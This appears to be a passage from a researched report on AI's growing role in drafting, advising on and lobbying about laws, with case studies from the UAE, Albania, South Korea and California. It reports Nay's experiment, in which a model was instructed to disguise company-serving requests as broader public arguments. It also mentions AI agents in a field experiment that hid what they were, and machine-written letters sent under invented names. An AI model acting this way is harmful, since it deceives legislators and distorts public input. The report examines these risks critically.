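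In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates what fraction of a document is AI-written. Scores in 2021 were close to zero for every source. By 2026, documents from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, averaged 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.19). Pangram therefore attributed about 13% of the average document's text to AI, which does not establish that AI wrote 13% of the regulator's rules.

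The study found no sign of AI-written text in the US Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed and final rules. It included only documents with AI-related keywords, 86 of them from 2026, so the result is weak evidence about how the Department of Transportation was drafting rules on aircraft or pipelines. The American sources with the highest scores were an army journal and the news pages of DARPA, the military research agency. The maker of Pangram, the detector used, paid for part of the study, and there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram handles Chinese, so the contrast between China and the United States is uncertain.

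Both studies also measure wording, which is an imperfect guide to who controlled the content. If a legislator settled every point of policy herself and let Claude write the sentences, a detector would flag the text. If an aide took an exception straight from ChatGPT and reworded it, a detector would probably miss it, even though the AI system had more influence in that case.

### Staff, lobbyists and other ghostwriters

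Legislators have long introduced bills that other people wrote. Legal experts told NPR that staff often write the text, and that interest groups and lobbyists frequently supply bills that lawmakers adopt with few or no changes. An organisation that wants the same law in many American states can write one model bill and offer it to a friendly legislator in each. If unelected people have long held this much authority, an AI system may look like another ghostwriter. However, NPR gives no figures, and a lobbyist's bill may change a good deal before it passes.

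Shu-Yi Oei and Leigh Osofsky interviewed government tax counsels for a 2019 article that TaxProf Blog summarises. The article describes an older arrangement in which members of Congress made the broad policy choices and a few specialists controlled how these became statutory language. Control later spread to more people, including outside groups. Tax scholar George Yin found that committee staff numbers fell after 1994, most sharply at the House tax committee, and that partisan staff became more involved in tax legislation. Real authority over the details of tax law has therefore moved from one group of unelected people to another, with no change in who votes on bills.

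This history partly supports the ghostwriter comparison, but it also shows how members kept some control over their drafters. Specialists questioned the staff before writing, and expert drafters wrote committee reports alongside the bill. Members used these reports when deciding on the text. A member who disliked a clause could ask its author what it was for. A language model will also give a reason when asked, but the reason may have little to do with how it came to write the clause. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs an AI consultancy, makes a similar objection in McQue's article. A staff member can lie about her reasons too, but she risks her job by doing so.

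A lobbyist's interests are also easier to allow for. A legislator who receives a bill from a bankers' association knows to look for what the banks stand to gain. With a chatbot's draft, she has no such warning, even though the company behind the chatbot may have a stake in the law. Monique Priestley, a state legislator in Vermont, worries that AI companies could shape their models' output to suit their own policy interests. When she asked a model about the risks of AI, she was surprised to get evidence that AI is risky. Her test is mildly encouraging, but a company that wanted to influence a bill would attract less attention by slanting a definition in a long draft than by slanting the answer to a direct question about AI risk.

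A bank's lawyers and a consumer group's lawyers leave out different things when they draft bills, and each side has a motive to find what the other has hidden. If both use the same base model, they may overlook the same problem. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that these models learn from existing laws, so they may pull new laws towards past practice. Model bills also spread identical text across states, but researchers can trace them by matching the words. A language model can word the same policy choice differently in every state, and the matching would then fail.

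Priestley says that policy staff in Vermont fear a lobbyist could hand AI-written language directly to a committee chair and have it passed without a lawyer reviewing it. She knows of no case in which this has happened.

In other respects, AI systems could strengthen legislators. Calo notes that interns aged about twenty write a lot of legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. Vermont legislators have no paid staff, and one of them, Priestley, uses language models to compare other states' laws and test changes to her own bills, then has another person review the results. A legislator in her position may depend less on lobbyists because she no longer needs one to write a first draft. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI could restore part of what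 Congress lost after Hussey if staff used it to question a proposal repeatedly instead of asking it once for a finished bill.

Whether such a legislator could take over the drafting again depends on who still knows how to do it. Calo warns of "de-skilling", in which lawmakers never learn to draft because a tool has always done it for them. Staff cuts can also reduce drafting expertise. The Department of Transportation had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, by the time ProPublica reported the department's plan to use Gemini. The House drafting office, by contrast, has 59% more attorneys than it did in the 2019–2020 Congress, but their average experience has fallen by 22%.

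## AI systems that advise on what to propose and how to vote

A legislature could keep all its expert drafters and still lose control over which bills they write and which of those pass. An AI system that advises ministers on what to propose affects agenda-setting. One that advises legislators on how to vote has its effect later, once there is a proposal to accept, amend or reject.

Controlling the agenda can give someone more influence than a vote. The data-theft law set no penalty for failing to report, so suppose five legislators consider adding a fine. Their preferred amounts are $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, and each favors whichever option is closer to her own figure. If they can amend the proposal freely, they should settle on $30,000, because a majority prefers it to any other amount. But suppose a minister offers them a single figure to accept or reject, and rejecting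 it means no fine. A fine of $1,000 would pass unanimously, and a fine of $59,000 would pass by three votes to two, because the legislator who wants $30,000 is slightly closer to $59,000 than to zero. The minister can therefore get either amount, or anything in between, without casting a vote. If she takes her figure from an AI system without questioning it, the system's output determines the fine.

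An adviser can also affect the law by leaving out an option. If nobody suggests a fine, legislators don't vote on one, and there is no record of a decision.

### The United Arab Emirates' Regulatory Intelligence Office

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan to let an AI system suggest laws. In April 2025 the government announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, and created a Cabinet unit, the Regulatory Intelligence Office, to oversee the work, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025).

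The system starts from a database of the country's legislation, regulations and case law, including those of financial zones with their own legal systems. A government white paper calls this a "unified regulatory digital twin", meaning a copy of the whole body of law that is updated as the law changes. The plan is to add court judgments and data from government services so that officials can track each law's practical effects.

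The AI system then searches for gaps, conflicts and redundant rules, and proposes amendments. It can draft the new text within limits that people set, and simulate its economic and social effects before the law is issued. Afterwards it compares the results with chosen measures of success, and officials can use the comparison to decide on further changes, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*.

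An AI system's proposals depend heavily on who chooses its measures of success. Suppose builders wait 40 days for a safety permit. If the system measures success by waiting times, it may propose abolishing the permit, but if it counts accidents, it may propose hiring more inspectors. An official who sees only the first proposal may approve it without realising that a different measure would have produced the second.

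Human legislators are to approve and issue every regulation, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said in January 2026 that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)). This principle protects officials' formal authority, but their real authority is less secure because they may be unable to judge the AI proposals for themselves.

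Officials project that the system could shorten the legislative process by up to 70%. The source of the saving matters more than its size. Suppose a law now takes 40 weeks, with 30 for research and drafting and 10 for human review. A 70% cut leaves 12 weeks. Unless research and drafting shrink to two weeks, the reviewers, who are supposed to hold the authority, get less time to use it. The white paper does put coherence and clarity ahead of speed.

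The UAE's legislature, the Federal National Council, could do little to check this use of AI. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members, and an electoral college that the rulers also select chooses the rest. The council can debate and amend federal bills but cannot introduce them, and the president can issue a law over its objections with the approval of the rulers' Supreme Council. The AI system is therefore unlikely to take much power from elected members, who have little. It is more likely to take power from the ministry officials who now notice problems and suggest remedies.

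Some of that power could go to outside companies. Presight, part of the Emirati technology group G42, and the consultancy PwC worked on the white paper, and PwC is helping to design the system, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026).

A stronger parliament that adopted the same system could reject its proposals, but members would struggle to dispute a forecast without access to the data and simulation behind it. The government would both propose the law and supply the main evidence that it would work.

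AI is further along in advising than in lawmaking. In June 2025 the UAE's prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In September 2026 the government launched a Cabinet AI adviser, which it expects to make decisions faster and more accurate (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). But on 20 November Al Hammadi said the government was still working to develop the legislative system (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026).

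Bills also pass through a council that reviews them and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. The government has renamed it the AI and Development Council and made it responsible for expanding the use of AI across federal agencies (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*). Its members therefore have the job of promoting AI, though they are also the people best placed to question an AI system's proposals before ministers see them.

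### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has given an AI system a higher title but apparently a smaller role in legislation. In September 2025, it appointed Diella, a virtual assistant on a government website, as a minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that Diella would rid public procurement of corruption. Diella has addressed parliament on a large screen, though DW notes that people may write its script.

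On 8 October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The court found that the members lacked standing and that the disputed provisions had no constitutional effect of their own. It also said that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. On that reasoning, Diella is a minister in name but has no formal authority.

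Diella's advice may still be influential, and so may the people who control it. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the state agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging by September 2026.

A second Albanian plan bears more directly on lawmaking. In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each member of parliament from his party. They would take notes on debates, brief members on what they had missed and suggest how to respond to particular legislation. Rama said they would have their "mother's" knowledge of European Union law (Euronews (2025)). The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, but there was no sign of a launch by early December.

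If the assistants do appear, the ruling party's 83 members will get advice from a common source that the government commissioned. Parliament is supposed to hold the government to account, and a member who wanted to criticise a government bill might reasonably look for a different adviser.

### South Korea's argument over Gemini

Many politicians already consult commercial chatbots. On long drives, Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama asks ChatGPT about public health insurance (Han 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). President Trump says he uses AI but won't say how.

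South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more open about consulting AI, and it hurt him politically. In October 2026 he wanted the heads of two agencies, one that investigates serious crimes and one that prosecutes them, to attend Cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that the agencies might have to investigate the president or his ministers. Lee posted answers from Google's model under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to these answers, excluding the two officials would contradict the law that places their agencies under the president (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*).

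Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions and got answers that suited them. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agencies' neutrality and got a warning that it could. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Another opposition member asked why the country didn't simply replace the president with Gemini.

The episode is weak evidence that an AI system influenced policy. Lee had been calling since January for the agency heads to attend, and his office said that he used Gemini only to check facts about the law. The backlash suggests that voters may punish a leader who appears to take instructions from a chatbot. Cary Coglianese summarised the complaint for NPR as "We elected a president, not an algorithm". But voters can put this pressure only on politicians who reveal what they asked a chatbot.

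### Why separate advisers give similar advice

The Korean dispute also shows that politicians who use the same model can get different advice. They can ask different questions, and a model can answer the same question differently at different times. But products built on the same base model still share tendencies, because they all compute their answers from the numerical settings fixed in its training. A supplier can add instructions or documents, but if training left the model poor at identifying how a tax rule affects farmers, ten legislators who consult ten such products may all overlook the farmers.

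Legislators who ask a model the same question will tend to get similar advice, even if its answers vary randomly. If it recommends a certain bill 80% of the time, ten legislators who each ask will on average get eight recommendations in favour. The answers will be even more alike if parliament supplies one assistant that gives every member the same briefing and frames the question the same way.

Using a rival company's model helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different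 companies.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If k advisers make errors of similar size with a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent advisers, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1.

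These figures don't prove that the models reason alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more often than random guessers. In Spiro's measure, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had reached that number in different ways. Neither study directly measures advice on how to vote, because questions such as whether to raise a tax have no answer key.

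How much people absorb from the models is also uncertain. Spiro found that ChatGPT's release had no detectable effect on the forecasts of a skilled online community, after allowing for the movement towards the truth that would have happened anyway. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models. A legislator facing an unfamiliar bill an hour before the vote may be more willing to take a model's advice.

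Each legislator may still be right to choose the best assistant available. But Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared method of evaluation can look best to every user and leave the group worse off, because its users make errors in the same cases (*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026)). The same concern applies to case law when judges share a model.

### Ten votes in a chamber of 100

Suppose a chamber has 100 members, a tied vote fails, and everyone votes yes or no at random. A given member decides the result only if exactly 50 of the other 99 vote yes, because her yes then makes 51 and her no leaves a tie. The probability of this is C(99,50)/2⁹⁹, where C(99,50) is the number of ways to choose 50 members from 99. That is about 7.96%.

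If ten members always follow the same assistant, they decide the result whenever between 41 and 50 of the other 90 vote yes. With 41, the ten can bring the total to the 51 needed to pass the bill, and with 50, they can still defeat it by voting no. Adding the probabilities of these ten possible counts gives about 71%. Whoever controls the assistant's advice is therefore about nine times as likely as a single member to decide the vote, without holding a seat.

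The assistant can affect the outcome even if the members don't always follow its advice. If each follows it 60% of the time and otherwise votes at random, a change in the advice from no to yes raises the bill's chance of passing by about 46 percentage points, compared with 71 if they always follow it.

Real legislators don't vote at random, and the result changes a great deal once that assumption goes.

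| How the rest of the chamber votes | One member decides | Ten members voting together decide |
|---|---|---|
| Each member is 50% likely to vote yes | 8% | 71% |
| Each member is 60% likely to vote yes | 1.3% | 22% |
| Parties fix 45 votes for and 45 against | 25% | 100% |
| Parties fix 55 votes for and 35 against | 0% | 0% |

In the last two rows, parties control 90 votes and ten members are free to choose. The figures for one member assume that the other nine free members vote at random. The ten always decide the outcome when the parties are evenly matched, and never do when one party has a secure majority.

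Party discipline can also stop members from following an assistant's advice. Suppose the government has 55 seats and the opposition 45, and ten members use the same assistant. The ten can defeat a government bill only if at least five of them belong to the governing party and vote against it. In a parliament where members rarely rebel, an assistant for ordinary members may have almost no effect on votes.

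But discipline also makes it more valuable to persuade the party's leaders. If the governing party sets its position by an internal majority and everyone then follows it, 28 of its 55 members can determine the result for the whole chamber. If a leader decides alone, an assistant that persuades her has in effect persuaded all 55. The random-voting calculation would not capture this, because it treats every member as a separate decision-maker.

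Party whips, the members who organise their colleagues' votes, have long produced blocs of more than ten members. Albania's 83 ruling-party members would presumably vote together on most bills without AI assistants. A whip can also do things an AI assistant cannot, such as blocking a rebel's promotion or threatening to expel her from the party. An assistant might weaken the whips' influence by giving a member an independent explanation of a bill that her party wants her to support without reading.

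A party whip is easier to hold to account than an AI assistant. Members know who gave the instruction and which party it serves, and they can demand a reason, rebel or replace the leaders the whip works for. Much of this happens in private, but the votes are usually public, and voters can remove the party at the next election, whereas they can't vote out the company that supplies an assistant. Members of rival parties who use the same model may not know they have become a bloc, and a software update could change the advice to all of them overnight. Parliament could reduce the problem by publishing which assistants its members use and the instructions those assistants run on, and by testing the advice on past bills before each update.

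## AI lobbying and the persuasion of lawmakers

Unlike a legislator's adviser, a lobbyist works for a client who wants something from the legislator. Companies lobby about AI, human lobbyists use AI in their work, and an AI system might one day plan and carry out a lobbying campaign itself. These three activities have very different consequences for who controls the law.

Lobbying about AI is already a large business. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all US federal lobbyists worked on AI issues. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) puts their number at 3,570 in 2025 and adds that companies and trade groups made up 91 of the 100 organisations that hired the most of them. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from this work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. *K-Street AI Spending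 Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that they earned another $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier.

Lobbying over AI law is people lobbying other people about a product, as they do about cars and medicines, and it gives AI systems no power over law. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models congressional staff use for drafting, are among the biggest spenders.

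Whether an AI system is lobbying or is only a lobbyist's tool depends on who makes the choices. If a lobbyist picks the bill, the client's position and the legislators to approach, and has Claude write the emails, she is lobbying with a tool. If the client only tells an agent to protect its profits, and the agent finds a bill, decides to oppose it and writes to the committee, the agent is lobbying.

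### Lobbying as a subsidy

The evidence doesn't fit very well with the common idea that lobbyists buy votes or talk legislators into changing their minds. Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. Campaign donations are surprisingly small. One estimate is that American farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by giving an extra $180, and on a 1990 bill by giving an extra $130. Public-interest groups with no donations to offer still get meetings.

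Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists mostly help like-minded legislators get more done. A legislator cares about many issues but has too few staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and can supply research, draft amendments, speeches and a count of likely votes. This help lets the legislator make more progress on a goal she already had, so the lobbyist does not need to change her mind.

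Suppose a legislator's staff spend 20 hours a month on rental housing and 80 on everything else. A landlords' association that shares her views writes a housing speech that would have taken her staff ten hours. If she divides the ten hours saved in the same proportion, housing gets two and her other causes get eight. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant, and it gives the landlords little in return for their work.

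They think that most lobbying works more like a matching grant, because a lobbyist can't introduce an amendment or bargain with other members. The legislator has to put in some effort of her own to make use of the help. Let m be the hours of help that the association adds for each hour her staff spend on housing. In one simple version of the model, the ratio of staff hours on housing to staff hours on everything else is

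0.25 × (1 + m)^(σ − 1)

The 0.25 is the original ratio of 20 to 80. The parameter σ measures how readily she trades progress on one issue for progress on another.

| Hours of help per staff hour (m) | Staff hours on housing, σ = 0.5 | Staff hours on housing, σ = 1 | Staff hours on housing, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 33 |
| 9 | 7 | 20 | 71 |

She uses the help to free her staff for other work when σ is low, but spends most of her month on housing when σ is high, even though her opinions haven't changed and nobody has paid her. The total work on housing rises in every column. Even at σ = 0.5 and m = 9, her staff's 7 hours bring in about 66 hours of help.

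The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig draws a darker conclusion from the same model, according to a summary by Matt Yglesias in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Lobbyists' help is not equally available for every cause, so legislators drift towards the parts of their agenda that moneyed interests also support. Legislators still vote as they like, but clients who can afford lobbyists gain some control over which proposals come up.

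AI makes this help much cheaper to provide. An association that could once afford to match each staff hour with one of its own might now match it with nine. But its rivals can do the same. If every cause offers the same match, no issue is more attractive than before, and the legislator in the example goes back to spending 20 hours on housing. The Congressional Data Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform* describes a step in that direction, a platform that uses Claude to draft sample bill text, letters and policy briefs. As a Senate fellow, one of the platform's founders had noticed that advocacy groups and industry lobbyists differed in their effect on legislation and in how well they knew whom to approach.

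AI may also change whom lobbyists approach, by making their help to legislators quicker to produce. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists seldom approach uncommitted legislators, who might waste the help. That waste matters much less if a tailored brief takes a minute to produce, so undecided members can expect to hear from more lobbyists.

A legislator still has only so many meetings, favours to call in and chances to speak, and a chamber that receives ten times as many amendments cannot hold ten times as much debate. Staff who receive 200 competent briefs will probably read the ones from people they know. Professional lobbyists may therefore keep their advantage, because they sell trust and access as well as research. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress. An AI agent writing from a new email address has no reputation to lose, so a legislator has good reason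 to ignore it.

### Nay's experiment and the agents of 2026

The first well-known test of an AI lobbyist dates from January 2023. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, John Nay (2023) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business. He prompted the model to assess whether the bill might affect the company and to provide an explanation and a confidence level. If the answer was yes, the model drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

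Nay tested the model on 485 pairs of bills and companies, each labeled by whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model's answer matched the label in 75.1% of cases. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so always answering "no" would have scored 70.9%, or about 20 fewer correct answers. The model's predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored only 52.2%. The newer model was also overconfident. It gave 433 of its answers a confidence above 90%, but 79% of those were right.

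The model's first letters were poor lobbying. Writing for Alkermes, a drug company, about a bill to let the government negotiate medicine prices, it warmly supported the negotiations. Nay then introduced the deception himself, by adding to the instructions that the company wanted to maximise its profits and that the letter should give broader reasons for changes really meant to help the company. In the next letter, the model still praised the bill but asked negotiators to consider what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing.

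These models are long out of date, and Nay measured only whether a model could spot a relevant bill, which is the start of a lobbyist's job. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but his argument still matters. Nay thinks AI should stop short of making law. He sees law as the best democratic record of what people value, so AI systems can learn from it. If AI systems shape the law, they will be learning partly from their own influence. The same problem would affect law-following AI, whose legitimacy comes from humans having chosen the rules.

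Nay thinks many separate lobbying tools could each nudge policy a little until the law had moved somewhere that neither citizens nor human lobbyists would have taken it, even if no AI system had ambitions of its own. One could reply that lobbyists distorted the law long before AI, and Nay's claim that legislation largely reflects citizens' beliefs is open to doubt. Nay grants that AI might help non-profits and ordinary citizens by making lobbying cheaper. He also leaves open the point at which a helpful tool begins to make law.

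Lobbyists can now buy agents that do much more than Nay's model did. Quorum (2026), a company that sells software to corporate lobbying teams, launched one in June. It checks up to five of a client's web pages several times a day. When the client publishes a press release, the agent rewrites it for legislators, stressing matters such as jobs in their districts, and prepares an email to a saved list of recipients. A member of the client's team has to review and send every draft.

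Another agent, which Quorum released in July, comes closer to making the client's decisions. It picks out the bills that matter to the client and suggests a position and a priority for each, which the team then confirms. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the team has formal authority over the client's position, but a busy team that confirms every suggestion without reading the bill has given the software real authority. The client's executives may notice a mistaken position when they see it, but a legislator who receives the email cannot tell whether a person chose the position.

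An advertisement from Quorum shows its assistant writing two messages about Medicare, the public health insurance programme, one for opponents of cuts and one for supporters of reform. Human lobbyists also tailor their arguments, but they take longer. FiscalNote, which sells data on laws and regulations, now lets clients connect their own AI agents directly to that data. An agent that also had access to an email account could in principle do everything from finding a bill to writing to its sponsor. Clients decide how much an agent does alone, and they have a strong incentive to save on human review.

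### Letters from the public

Legislators also learn what voters want from their letters. A letter used to be fairly good evidence that somebody cared, because it took effort to write. Campaigners were faking this kind of evidence well before ChatGPT. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Contractors for the broadband industry had submitted more than 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student on the other side had submitted over 7.7 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), an analysis of a California bill. Most of the fakes were crude. Only 6% of all the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total.

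A language model can make every letter to a lawmaker different. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe their test of whether legislators would notice machine-written letters. In 2020, they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on these letters to write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by the model, to roughly 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates.

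The AI letters got replies only about two percentage points less often than those written by people. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health, and the AI letters did slightly better on education, though that difference could have been due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the AI letters trailed by about four points. Some AI letters contained mistakes that revealed how they were written, such as one in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

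A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but not that the letter changed a vote, and the office may have sent a standard paragraph. Still, GPT-3 was a weak model by present standards, and a modern one would be unlikely to make errors such as describing Rebecca Johnson as a father. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some congressional offices now use AI to sort their mail, so staff may also be reading letters less closely. An AI-written letter may then reach the legislator only as part of a total compiled by another AI system.

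The best-known real campaign targeted the South Coast Air Quality Management District in 2025. The district, which regulates air pollution for a region including much of Los Angeles, was considering rules that would impose fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. An agenda item usually attracts no more than five comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. In June the board rejected the rules seven to five, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

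The evidence doesn't fully support that headline, because nobody outside the campaign has established what the AI did. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted over half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which is believable for genuine supporters. But when the district asked a small sample of the supposed senders, five answered, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false, but they suggest that some were.

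It is also hard to say whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the outcome. But the board faced a lot of other pressure. The consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any penalty on gas appliances in court.

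In the San Francisco Bay Area, residents also told a newspaper that they had not written the comments submitted to the local air regulator under their names. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes a British service called Objector, which scans planning applications, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches for people who oppose a development near their homes. Objector's users are real people with a real grievance, so the problem there is volume. A planning office that needs an hour to answer each objection can't keep up with a program that produces one in minutes.

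If legislators stop trusting letters, they will have to rely on other evidence. Kreps and Kriner suggest polls and town meetings, but polls cost money and town meetings favour people with free evenings. A careful letter from someone about her own clinic may count for less among thousands of AI-generated ones, while a lobbyist with an appointment loses no influence.

### Persuading voters and persuading legislators

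AI systems can change what voters think, as well as what they appear to think. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) cites large experiments in which people's attitudes to policies shifted after they read messages from language models. Disclosure may do little to prevent this, since *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labelled messages were no less persuasive. *How Far Did They Go?* itself examines a field experiment, which ended early, in which AI agents hid what they were. It raises the concern that a model can seem to have authority it lacks, for instance by writing as though it had professional experience.

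Campaigns can't ensure that voters read their messages the way researchers can with participants in an experiment. AI agents now hold text conversations with American voters, and OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reports figures from a seller of the service. About 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Texting 100,000 people would therefore produce 500 to 2,000 long conversations. If one in twenty of these conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain 25 to 100 votes, enough to decide a very close local race but few others.

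The defaults a company sets for its AI models could matter more than campaigns. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whoever supplies the cheapest or most popular model could influence its users' attitudes without their noticing, and that wealthy people might fund models for this purpose, as they have funded newspapers. Legislators would then be responding to voters' real preferences, which a company had helped to shape.

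Results from experiments on voters may not apply to legislators. A participant in an experiment usually has little at stake and nobody to consult. A legislator who receives a persuasive email about a tax has staff who can check it, a party that has probably taken a position, and a lobbyist for the other side with a reason to point out errors. She also hears from committee colleagues and party whips, and may have to defend her vote in public. Hall and Deardorff think it is fairly uncommon even for professionals who know a legislator well to change her preferences.

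These protections are weakest on obscure clauses, where the party has no position and nobody on the other side is paying attention. They also weaken if the staff check the email by asking a chatbot. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That puts AI about level with experts and web searches. The survey didn't measure how often anyone changed position as a result, but lobbyists now have a reason to care about the answers congressional staff get from chatbots.

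Under the subsidy model, a lobbyist finds a legislator who already agrees with her and provides a finished amendment. This doesn't require persuasion, so experiments on attitude change would not detect this kind of influence.

### What lobbying law covers

US lobbying law mostly requires disclosure. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is an individual who receives payment from a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of her working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Preparation and research for the contacts count towards the 20%. A company that lobbies for itself must register only if at least one employee meets this definition and its lobbying spending passes a threshold.

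An "individual" in American law ordinarily means a human being, so an AI agent cannot be a lobbyist under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. When a person reviews and sends an email drafted by AI, that person has clearly made the contact. If an AI agent sends the email on its own, the message may still be a communication on a client's behalf, but no individual made it. Nay asked in 2023 how disclosure law should treat such messages, and this is still unclear under the act's definition.

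AI can also reduce disclosure without any autonomous agent. Suppose a company's only lobbyist works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them, or 25%, on lobbying. An AI system takes over the research and drafting, which cuts her lobbying time to five hours, or 12.5%. She contacts as many legislators as before, but she no longer meets the definition of a lobbyist, and her employer no longer has to register. The act also leaves a separate gap in disclosure because it does not treat written comments in a public proceeding as lobbying contacts.

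The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and the right to petition the government. A person who has ChatGPT write to her senator is using both rights, much as if she had paid a lawyer to write the letter. Courts would probably strike down a law against AI-assisted letters. These rights belong to the sender. Whether a company run by AI could claim them is a question about legal personhood.

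California's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a human being has contacted a government agency. It also establishes that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own comments and requests if the volume is reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Repeating Kreps and Kriner's experiment on a California agency could now be illegal, because it used a fictitious person, Rebecca Johnson.

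The Assembly's privacy committee was unsure what the definition of "person" would change, because no agency was treating AI systems as people. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, arguing that officials could not tell AI comments from human ones without interrogating the people who sent them, and that California lets people comment at local meetings under an alias. The law allows agencies to use detection software, which might show that AI wrote a comment. But using AI to write a comment is legal. The offence depends on whether the named person agreed to send it, so an agency has to ask that person, as the air-quality district did.

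SB 1159 does not change the state's lobbying law, the Political Reform Act, which already bans lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support and from writing to officials in the name of an invented person or a real person who has not consented. Until this year, a company that employed lobbyists could do the same without breaking the act, as long as no lobbyist or lobbying firm took part. AB 1736, signed on 13 July 2026, closes that gap, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections.

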